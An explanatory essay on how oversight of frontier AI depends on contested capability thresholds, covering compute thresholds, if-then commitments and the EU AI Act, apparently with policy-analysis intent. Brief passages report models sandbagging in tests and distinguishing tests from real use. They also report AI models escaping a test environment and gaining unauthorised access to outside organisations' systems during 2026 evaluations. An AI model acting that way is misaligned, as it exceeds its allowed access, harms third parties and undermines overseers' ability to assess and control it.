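# Oversight that depends on contested forecasts of AI capability

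## How oversight comes to depend on a capability threshold

Governments and AI companies reserve some of their oversight for the most capable models. Their laws and policies set a capability threshold, a level of ability, or of some stand-in for ability, above which extra duties or powers apply. If a model is above the threshold, an overseer (a regulator, a ministry or sometimes a safety board inside the company) may inspect, restrict or stop the developer's work. Before the overseer can use these powers, someone has to classify the model as above or below the threshold. People often disagree about this classification because it depends on estimates of what the model can do now or will be able to do later.

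### Standing and conditional authority

American mine inspectors need no such decision. The U.S. Code's *Inspections, investigations, and recordkeeping* section gives them a right of entry to every mine. They may not warn the operator before a safety inspection, and they must inspect each underground mine in full at least four times a year. This standing authority does not depend on the state of the mine. The same section also creates conditional authority, which exists only while a stated condition holds. If a mine gives off more than 200,000 cubic feet of methane in 24 hours, inspectors must also make a spot inspection at least every 15 working days. The interval drops to 10 working days above 500,000 cubic feet and to five above a million.

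The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also combines standing and conditional authority. The NRC's *IRRS Question and Response Report* (2010) describes a baseline programme that every power reactor receives "regardless of performance", with some inspectors working full time at the site. Supplemental inspections follow when performance indicators or other inspections, chiefly the baseline ones, show that a plant's performance has declined. The NRC therefore uses its standing authority to collect the evidence that triggers its conditional authority. An overseer with only conditional authority cannot do this. It may inspect a model only if the model is above the threshold, but it may have no way to find that out without an inspection.

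One reason to make oversight conditional on a threshold is that it reduces the work involved. The NRC's baseline and routine status checks take about 2,600 hours at a site with a single reactor, and a threshold spares most firms inspection on that scale. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) gives examples from other fields: US labour law exempts businesses with under $500,000 in annual revenue from certain record-keeping, and the Federal Reserve gives extra scrutiny to banks with $250 billion or more in assets. The reduction could be large in AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can train models at the frontier, and only once or twice a year, so a threshold based on computing power would exempt everyone else.

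Uncertainty about the risk is another reason to tie oversight to a capability threshold. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for firm evidence may leave society exposed. A conditional power seems to avoid this dilemma because legislators write the rule now, but most of its burdens apply only if the dangerous capability appears.

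### If-then commitments

The conditional approach also lets people agree on a rule even if they disagree about how AI will develop. Holden Karnofsky made this case in a September 2024 primer on if-then commitments for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and must delay deployment or further development if they are not ready. Karnofsky had worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the first company policies of this kind appeared in late 2023. By the time of the primer, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed versions, and sixteen companies had announced that they would produce similar policies. Karnofsky hoped that companies would try out these commitments first and that regulators would eventually enforce them.

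In Karnofsky's worked example, the "tripwire" is a model's ability to advise a malicious person so well that this person would have a substantial chance (say, over 10 percent) of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. A developer whose model has this ability may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. Someone who expects the ability next year, and so expects to need strong safeguards soon, can accept this rule, as can someone who expects the ability never to arrive and so expects to pay for little more than some testing.

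The bargain gets the rule adopted, but these two people still disagree. They will argue again over how to classify each model when it comes up for testing, this time with a product launch at stake.

### The five parts of a conditional power

To work in practice, an if-then rule needs five parts: a quantity to measure, a threshold value, a party that decides whether the threshold has been crossed (the classifier), a rule that applies while that decision is unknown or disputed (the default), and the power that follows if it has been crossed. Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple rule that compares a quantity with a value and puts whoever surpasses it under more regulatory scrutiny. That definition leaves out the classifier and the default, which cause much of the difficulty.

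The table sets out the lowest step of the methane rule beside an invented law on AI models.

| Part | Methane rule for mines | Invented AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Methane released in 24 hours | How often a model, unaided, breaks into a simulated company network |
| Threshold value | More than 200,000 cubic feet | At least half of attempts |
| Party that classifies | The mine inspectorate | The developer |
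| Default during doubt | Ordinary inspections continue | The model counts as below the threshold |
| Power that follows | A spot inspection at least every 15 working days | The regulator may examine the model and delay its release by 90 days |

A hypothetical model, Heron, succeeds in four of its developer's ten test attempts, and the developer classifies it as below the threshold. An outside laboratory gives Heron better tools and gets six successes out of ten. The regulator wants to examine Heron but cannot, because the developer decides the classification and a disputed model counts as below the threshold. If disputed models counted as above it, the same two results would let the regulator examine Heron while the dispute continued. If the regulator decided the classification, it could rely on the laboratory's result over the developer's. If the threshold were instead based on training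 compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as in the European Union's AI Act, neither result would affect the classification.

Two releases in April 2026 show that formal safeguards can depend on whether a company's policy contains a relevant threshold. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed two of ten runs of TLO, a test of cyber ability. OpenAI classified it as "High" under its own policy, added safeguards and opened a programme for trusted users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better, completing six of ten, but according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), this triggered no formal duty under Anthropic's scaling policy because the policy had no threshold for cyber ability. The comparison covers only formal triggers, and a company can take precautions that its policy does not require. The paper proposes a common minimum standard under which any success on the test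 would trigger enhanced safeguards at both companies.

A rule may also fail if the regulated party alone decides whether the rule covers it, as Bommasani and colleagues warn, citing earlier AI policy in New York.

### Why a classification is often a forecast

Someone who classifies an AI model before release is usually estimating something that nobody has yet observed, whereas a mine inspector measures gas that is already coming out of the ground.

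Nobody can run the test that would settle whether a model has crossed the weapons tripwire. As Karnofsky explains in his Carnegie Endowment primer, the ideal experiment would give novices a laboratory and the model, ask them to produce and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Developers use substitutes, such as asking the model questions about biology or having volunteers attempt comparable laboratory work with a harmless organism, and then infer from the results whether the model has the ability that worries them. A poor score on an easy test is fairly good evidence that the ability is absent, but a high score settles little, because the model may have memorised similar problems and because answering questions is very different from guiding an amateur through months of work.

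Tests can also understate what a model can do. Results depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance with better prompts, tools or extra training. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites the evaluation group Apollo Research's observation that models which fail a bare test often succeed once testers improve the elicitation. On this view, a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation describes only one test set-up. Models may also perform worse in tests than in other settings, a pattern called sandbagging, which Bengio and colleagues report from experiments. They add that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that no set of pre-release tests can anticipate every later use.

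A model's capabilities also change after release. Users connect it to new software, and developers fine-tune it (train it further on a narrower set of examples) and find better ways to use it. Classifying a model as below a capability threshold therefore means predicting that nobody will get that capability out of it, even with tools that do not exist yet.

Waiting for better evidence can take too long and may not settle the question. Anthropic (2026) reports that it supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out whether its models raised biological risks. The results remained ambiguous, and more powerful models become available before such studies end. A rule about how to train a dangerous model also has to apply before anyone can test whether the model is dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but can get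 final test results only once the model exists and can measure its effects on the public only after release.

### False alarms, misses and the burden of proof

A forecast can wrongly place a model above the capability threshold (a false alarm) or below it (a miss).

Both errors happen easily. If Heron's true success rate, with the tools held fixed, is 60 percent, it belongs above the threshold of one half. In ten independent attempts, it will still score four or fewer about 17 percent of the time, and the developer will miss that it has crossed the threshold. A weaker model with a true rate of 40 percent will score five or more about 37 percent of the time, which is a false alarm. The regulator could add a safety margin by lowering the pass mark to three successes. The chance of missing Heron then falls to about 1 percent, but the weaker model sets off a false alarm 83 percent of the time.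 Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer suggests a similar buffer, in which safeguards start when tests show that a model is near the tripwire. A hundred attempts, with the pass mark back at one half, would bring both errors below 3 percent, but no number of attempts can correct for a tool that the testers never tried.

A false alarm delays the developer, costs it money, and keeps a useful product from its customers, while a miss mostly harms the public. The burden of proof is the duty to supply the evidence. Whoever carries it loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and so bears the risk of error. The burden usually falls on the party that the default goes against, but a law could separate the two. For example, it could hold a disputed model back at once but release it after 90 days unless the regulator proves that the model has the ability.

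Evidence about what AI models can do may usually be inconclusive. Karnofsky thought it would probably never be possible to rule out a tripwire capability completely. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high either. A law that required developers to rule out such a capability entirely might never allow a capable model to be released. If the overseer instead had to prove that the capability was present, models in the ambiguous zone would not be restricted.

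In 2025 several developers announced either that they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold or that a model had set off an early warning. Bengio and colleagues report that these developers applied stricter safeguards as a precaution. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes a fixed point at which developers should change their default assumption. Testers would design "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could, in principle, run and use for key decisions, even if they are costly and difficult. A model that did well on them might still lack the dangerous ability, but testers would have no practical way left to check, so the developer should assume a strong possibility that the model has the ability and act on that assumption.

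### Who holds the power in a dispute

One claim to test against the cases is that disputes over classification move power to the party that makes the forecast. There is good reason to suspect this, because developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, and Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders often do not. A developer that makes the forecast also picks the tests, decides how much effort to put into them and interprets borderline scores. It has a stake in the result, too. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, recounts one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its scaling policy in February 2026: reaching a higher threshold would have brought very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. If an overseer gains authority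 only when the developer makes such a declaration, the developer can prevent oversight by never making it.

The rival claim is that power lies with whoever the default favours when a model's capabilities are disputed. If the model must stay off the market until its developer proves it safe, an optimistic forecast alone won't get it released. But if the default allows the model to be sold, even a regulator with the best forecasters cannot stop the sale.

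The company decisions of 2025 cannot show whether the forecaster or the default determines the outcome, because each company made the forecast, chose the default and could rewrite its own policy. Better evidence comes from regimes that divide these roles. For example, the developer might make the forecast while the law holds the product back, or a ministry might make the forecast while the developer stays free to proceed in the meantime. If the default stays the same, a change of forecaster should change which side wins disputed cases if forecasters hold the power, but not if the default decides.

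## Choosing what the threshold measures

How much forecasting a regime needs depends on what it measures. A company can look up last year's revenue, but it can only guess how well a model it hasn't trained yet will break into computer networks. Lawmakers have mostly chosen among four measures: the computing power used to train a model, its results on capability tests, the size or spending of the company that develops it, and designation, in which an authority formally decides that a named model is subject to regulation.

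In their California report, Bommasani and colleagues asked when any threshold's result can be determined, how easily it can be measured and whether outsiders can verify it. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), commenting on the draft in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, added other tests, including how closely the measure follows the risk and how easily a developer can get round it. The table applies four of these tests to each measure.

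| Measure | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | How could a developer evade it? | How well does it track danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, as an estimate | Largely, from hardware and training records | Distil a larger model, or spend more computing after training | Loosely, and less well as methods improve |
| Capability tests | No, only predicted | Only with access to the model | Test weakly | Most closely, if testers draw out the model's full ability |
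| Company size or spending | Yes | Yes, from audited accounts | Split the business, or work through a small firm | Weakly for any single model |
| Designation | No | Only if the authority publishes its reasons | Withhold evidence or contest the decision | As well as the authority's evidence allows |

Capability tests come closest to measuring what an overseer cares about, and President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 based its main definition on capability. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes this definition, which covered large, broadly trained models that showed, "or could be easily modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. Developers cannot apply such a definition before training and may dispute it afterwards, so the order used a temporary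 compute threshold for its reporting duties until the Department of Commerce wrote more detailed conditions. The threshold was more than 10^26 operations of training compute, or more than 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order on taking office, but by then the compute threshold had spread to other laws.

### Estimating training compute

Developers of language models commonly estimate training compute with a short formula:

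training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text the model learns from. Processing one token takes two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

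Suppose Heron, the hypothetical model with the disputed hacking scores, has 400 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 that US state laws use. Heron would have crossed the EU threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens and would need about 42 trillion to reach the US one. The formula counts only the parameters used to process each token, and some models use only a small part of the network for each token. If Heron used a tenth of its parameters at a time, its training would take 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds.

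The measure is attractive mainly because the developer picks both numbers before training starts. The European Commission's guidelines describe the result as "reasonably straightforward for providers to estimate", as quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, outsiders can also verify the figure after training.

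There is no agreed standard for what to include, however. Most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The EU's count is cumulative and includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite industry observers who estimated that post-training, the later stages, made up 10 to 20 percent of a model's training compute, and many expected the share to grow. If pre-training takes 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP and post-training makes up a fifth of the total, the total is 1.06 × 10^25, so the model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 only if post-training is counted. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether a developer should count a run that crashed and restarted, or an experimental technique that added nothing, and they warn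 that two states with the same nominal threshold could answer differently.

Arnold and Bernardo think compute thresholds are still clearer than the alternatives, because models usually differ by orders of magnitude and most developers will know which side of the threshold they are on. That is probably right for most models. But the accounting questions matter for models near it, and a developer that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to aim just below it.

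### Why a fixed number loses its meaning

Training compute, even when measured perfectly, is only a proxy for ability, which is itself only a proxy for danger. As training compute rises, a model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly, but its practical abilities can improve in jumps. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on arithmetic until performance rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, nothing in the machine-learning literature identifies 10^26 FLOP as the point where catastrophic risk begins. Supporters of that threshold chose it to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

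Algorithmic progress changes how much compute a given ability requires. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites an estimate that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. At that rate, an ability that once took 10^25 FLOP would take about 10^24 two and a half years later. The compute used to train notable and frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. If that continued, the largest runs would become roughly 30 to 55 times bigger over the same two and a half years. A fixed threshold can therefore cover more and more unremarkable models while dangerous ones become possible below it. Arnold and Bernardo call this double error "truly unfortunate, but entirely plausible".

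Distillation lets a developer give a small model much of a large model's ability for a fraction of the compute, by training it on the large model's outputs. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the Commission responds by counting the original model's compute towards the distilled variant. That works when a company distils its own model, but a company that distils a rival's model through a public interface may not know how much compute to add.

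Fine-tuning leaves a similar gap. Under the European Commission's interpretation in its *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute. (The Act defines a provider as whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name.) For Heron a third is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so an outside company could use more compute than the European threshold to improve Heron without becoming a provider.

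Computation at the time of use may be the hardest of these problems, because it can improve a model's performance without extra training. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was trained to reason at length before answering, and it does better when it has more time to think. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Other leading companies copied the approach. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers in one pass may need only 10^24 if the model reasons for longer or makes many attempts. A customer with a large budget could therefore lift a model over a capability threshold after release, without changing the training compute its developer reported.

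Arnold and Bernardo offer a partial answer. When models use the same amount of compute at run time, the one trained with more compute still tends to do better. Overseers can therefore still use training compute to rank models, but they can no longer judge from it alone how capable the top model is.

### The first-filter defence

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these faults and propose a more limited use for the thresholds. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* appeared about a month after California's governor, Gavin Newsom, questioned such thresholds in his 2024 veto of SB 1047, a bill on the most advanced AI models. It proposes a two-stage system. Developers would test every model above a compute threshold for dangerous capabilities, and the government would restrict a model only if the tests found them. If a generation of models turned out to be harmless,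 the government would raise the threshold.

The article argues that without a filter, every new model would need expensive tests, which large companies could afford but start-ups could not. Other filters, such as the number of users, track a model's ability less closely than compute does and often come too late, because nobody can count users until after release. To cheat, a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a secret training run and then lie to the government about it, which the article describes as very unlikely.

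Using the compute threshold as a filter for testing is a good answer to the complaint about false alarms, since a false alarm leads only to a round of tests. It helps less with misses, because a model that falls below the threshold is never tested. *Transformer* concedes this and suggests counting other kinds of compute as well, or adding a clause for models that perform as well as those above the threshold.

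An earlier version of SB 1047 contained such a clause. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes how the May 2024 version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to match what such a model could do in 2024. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, the final version dropped this alternative and covered only models above 10^26 operations that *also* cost more than $100 million to train. A second test joined by "or" covers efficient small models that the first test misses, while a cost test joined by "and" exempts more models as computing gets cheaper. A casual reader can overlook the change, but it made the bill less likely to cover models that didn't need oversight and more likely to miss ones that did.

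### The EU procedure, step by step

The EU's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it meets either of two conditions, set out in the European Commission's *Article 51* (consolidated text of 27 July 2026, including that year's amendments). Either the model has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable tools and benchmarks, or the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model meets the first condition if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. This presumption is rebuttable, meaning that the classification holds automatically unless the affected party shows that it is wrong.

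Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* describes the first step as a self-assessment in which the provider calculates its training compute by the methods in the Commission's guidelines. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of the time when "it becomes known that it will be met", so Heron's developer could not wait for the end of training. The notice must contain the information that shows the model has met the condition. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports the Commission's reasoning that providers can foresee the crossing because they must plan large runs and allocate computing in advance. The provider therefore has to make a forecast, but only of how it will use its own computers.

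With the notice, the provider may argue that its model is an exception, but it has to demonstrate with "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model's specific characteristics keep it from presenting systemic risks. According to the European Commission's FAQ, it may argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Showing this is easier than ruling out danger. Heron's four successes in ten attempts are weak evidence of whether it could harm anyone, but they would support its developer's argument if the leading models succeeded nine times. The outside laboratory's result of six in ten would weaken that argument.

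If the arguments fall short, the Commission must reject them, and the model stays in the class. The Commission does not have to prove that Heron is dangerous, or even highly capable. The timing also favours the Commission. On its reading, a provider owes the extra duties from the moment its model meets the compute threshold, and even successful arguments release it only once it is told of the decision. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's reply. In the meantime, the developer can keep selling the model as long as it carries out the duties: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and securing the model against theft.

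Below 10^25 FLOP, the burden shifts to the Commission, and a model stays outside the class unless the Commission designates it. The criteria for designation are in an annex to the Act and include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that an alert needs a simple majority of the panel and must set out reasons and relevant facts. An alert also lets the Commission demand documents and evaluate the model. The Commission can therefore collect evidence about a model before it is in the class, which addresses part of the problem that a purely conditional overseer faces. But the panel still needs grounds for suspicion, and it may have none if a developer keeps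 a small, capable model to itself.

Once the Commission has designated a model, the burden moves back to the provider to show why the designation should be lifted. The provider can request reassessment after six months, but only if it gives objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission may then reassess the model but does not have to. If it keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

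The Commission decides how to classify models both above and below 10^25 FLOP, so the Act is useful for comparing the influence of forecasters with that of defaults. When the evidence about a model is inconclusive, the default determines the outcome, at least on paper, so a model above the threshold stays in the class and a model below it stays out.

### What the Code of Practice asks developers to predict

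Providers can show that they meet their duties by following a Code of Practice or by another method they can justify. The Code involves more forecasting than Article 52 does. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes several of its measures. Signatories assess systemic risks throughout a model's life and continue developing or using it only if they determine that those risks are acceptable. Their reports to the regulator describe how they expect the model to be used, including in building and checking other models, and outline the techniques and assets with which they intend to develop it further over the next six months.

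The Code also calls for some forecasts of capability. A signatory's safety framework divides systemic risk into tiers. Where it defines the tiers by capability, the signatory estimates when it will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of its models has reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, along with its assumptions. A wrong estimate does not take a model out of the systemic-risk class, since the compute presumption applies whatever the developer predicts. This seems wise, because it gives the developer less reason to play down future capability.

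### A line from 2023

By 2026 the main complaint about the 10^25 threshold was that it covered too many models. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the threshold reflected technology about two and a half years old and that observers expected tens of models to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the European Commission had not committed to one. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and its *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review".

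An outdated threshold does less harm under a rebuttable presumption than under a fixed rule. As the most advanced models improve, the developer of an ordinary 3 × 10^25 model finds it easier to show that its model is not among them. But every such developer still has to make the argument, and the Commission has to read it. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would spare them this work, but it would also take Heron out of the class along with the ordinary models. To bring Heron back, the Commission would have to make the case for designation itself. Raising the threshold therefore shifts the burden of proof from developers to the Commission for every model between the old threshold and the new one.

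### Whether the Act reaches internal testing

The first big enforcement dispute under the Act concerns incidents during model testing rather than compute. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

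Those powers don't cover research, which the Act exempts. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers think the exemption covers testing. If they are right, a model far above the compute threshold could break into someone's servers during testing and still not be subject to oversight.

Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, reviewed the relevant provisions before these incidents and called the Act's application to internal models an open question. One provision excludes models built and used solely for scientific research. Another excludes research, testing and development before a model goes into service or onto the market. Pistillo prefers to read both exclusions narrowly. On this reading, a company that deploys a model internally comes under the Act unless the model exists only for scientific research, while testing before deployment is arguably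 excluded. Pistillo distinguishes this question from the duties on models the Act already covers, which apply throughout a model's life, including development before release.

The facts of the OpenAI case support both sides. An internal cybersecurity evaluation looks like testing, but Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, cites OpenAI's own finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role, and argues that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act. The European Commission's FAQ gives this argument some support, because it treats a model as placed on the market if the provider uses it in internal processes essential to a product or service it supplies to others. A model that helps build a commercial successor might qualify, though the Commission's guidance does not bind the courts. Bastians and Herbosch conclude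 that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

The Commission has moved towards testing the point. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's account of that report, the Office had found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told the scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. According to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*, the panel held that meeting specially to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of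 models.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That theory fits the lifecycle duties that Pistillo distinguishes from the exemption. As of 6 December, the Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Any proceedings would follow an implementing regulation in force since 10 August. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation governs how providers give access to their models and respond to preliminary findings.

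### Compute and revenue tests in three US states

American state laws set thresholds for the company as well as the model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained model adaptable to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains such a model or starts to. It becomes a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties such as publishing a safety framework, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

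New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also combines a threshold of 10^26 operations with one of $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois's SB 315, which governs large frontier developers from the same date, pairs compute and revenue in the same way.

Heron falls outside all three laws, whatever its developer earns. If the developer trained a successor on 50 trillion tokens, the compute estimate would rise to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and California would treat the company as a frontier developer. With revenue of $80 million, it would still avoid the heavier duties. The revenue test protects start-ups, but it also exempts a laboratory that has billions from investors and little revenue. Revenue is poor evidence of what a company's models can do, though it does indicate how much the company can afford to spend on compliance.

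The states' tests leave little room for argument about who is covered. None of them measures how dangerous a model is, so a company cannot avoid coverage by claiming that its model is harmless, and a regulator cannot use the tests to reach a small company whose model looks alarming. SB 53 also avoids the European dispute over unreleased models because, as Pistillo notes, it expressly covers catastrophic risk from a large developer's internal use of its models.

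### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would drop the model test and apply frontier regulation based on characteristics of the company, such as whether its annual spending on AI research and development, or on computing, exceeds a set amount. They call this entity-based regulation, and it is common in American finance and insurance, where risky products also change quickly. They expect a suitable trigger to cover five to ten firms in the United States. Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House science office.

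They argue in part that a company is easier to keep track of than a model. A small model like o1-mini can fall below a compute threshold, and so can a model built on an architecture that an earlier, regulated AI system discovered. In the second case, lawmakers would have to decide whether the regulated system's contribution should bring the new model under the rules. A company-level trigger covers both models if the same large developer makes them. It also covers risks that aren't tied to a particular model, such as the theft of secret algorithms or sabotage by an insider.

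They also argue that dangerous properties are likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to assess, and that people still disagree about what those properties are and how to measure them. A law that applies only once a model shows such properties cannot help society learn about them beforehand, but one that already covers the developer can require it to report what it sees. In effect, regulators would have something close to the standing authority of mine inspectors, instead of authority conditional on a model's properties.

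For now, Arnold and Bernardo prefer compute thresholds, combined with other measures such as capability tests especially, over a company test. They argue that the special problems come from the models and not from their creators, who vary considerably. Transformer also argues that training compute tracks a model's performance better than the money spent on it does. A company test could miss a small firm that distils a powerful model or finds a much cheaper way to train one. A designation power like the EU's could cover that gap, and Ball and Ramakrishnan do not claim that their company-based approach should be the only one.

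The company test works better for a regime aimed mainly at the handful of companies at the frontier, because those companies are easy to identify and their unreleased models may matter more than the ones they sell. But the test determines only which companies the overseer may inspect. If the law also requires stronger security for any model that can help build a biological weapon, someone still has to decide which of a company's models can do that.

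## Forecasting early enough to act

An overseer can act on a forecast or wait until someone demonstrates the dangerous capability, but waiting may leave too little time. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found in 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the leading closed models in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its earlier tests. If a closed model showed a dangerous hacking ability in January, and the government then needed a year to write rules and hire inspectors, at that pace anyone could download a similar model by some time between May and August, and no overseer could recall the copies people had already made.

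Demonstrations can also come too late because testers were measuring the wrong abilities. Abaluck (2026) warns in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* that a dangerous change may happen first in an ability nobody measures.

Acting on a forecast risks a false alarm, and the overseer has no demonstration to point to when the developer objects.

### When a small chance justifies oversight

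Let p be the chance that a model has the capability, L the loss to expect if it does and nobody intervenes, r the share of that loss that oversight would prevent, and C the cost of the oversight. Without oversight, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the expected loss is p × (1 − r) × L, plus the cost C. Oversight is therefore worth imposing when

p × r × L > C, or equivalently p > C / (r × L)

Suppose the regulator is deciding whether to delay Heron's release by 90 days. The delay would cost $50 million and halve a possible $5 billion loss, so it is worthwhile if the chance of that loss is above 2 percent ($50 million divided by $2.5 billion). A forecaster who puts the chance at 1 percent expects the delay to save $25 million, and would release Heron on schedule. One who puts it at 10 percent expects the delay to save $250 million, and would order it. Both have applied the same rule correctly,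 so a government that appoints one of them has in effect decided the case.

Arguments about the other quantities can have the same effect. If the first forecaster thinks the loss would be $20 billion, the cut-off falls to 0.5 percent and even a 1 percent chance justifies the delay. If the developer persuades the regulator that a rival would launch first and the delay would cost $500 million, the cut-off rises to 20 percent, and the second forecaster has to release Heron too. A developer that cannot change the forecast can still dispute the cost of delay, which it knows more about than anyone else.

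Real forecasts can differ by much more than a factor of ten. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) for the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 percent to 1 percent. A safety measure that halved the risk of a trillion-dollar outbreak would be worth $25 million at the bottom of that range and $5 billion at the top. If it cost $50 million, it would easily be worth the money at the top of the range but not at the bottom.

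Starting with a cheap measure can limit the forecaster's influence. If an inspection costs $1 million and would prevent a tenth of the $5 billion loss, the cut-off is 0.2 percent, and both of Heron's forecasters would order it. The inspection may also bring their estimates closer together. After Parry and colleagues showed their forecasters the results of a laboratory trial and each other's answers, the estimates of outbreak risk fell into a notably narrower range.

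If the rule's cut-off is 2 percent, 49 out of 50 borderline delays will turn out to have been unnecessary. Each may have been the right decision, but the overseer will have to explain a long list of apparent false alarms.

### How early to set the trigger

The action rule compares acting now with never acting. An overseer that can afford to wait also needs to know how long. If a measured ability doubles every d months and oversight takes t months to start, the ability will go through t/d doublings in the meantime. The trigger therefore belongs at

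dangerous level × 2^(−t/d)

If oversight takes 12 months to start and the ability doubles every four months, the ability will double three times before oversight begins, so the trigger should be set at one eighth of the dangerous level. If the ability doubles every three months, the trigger should be set at one sixteenth.

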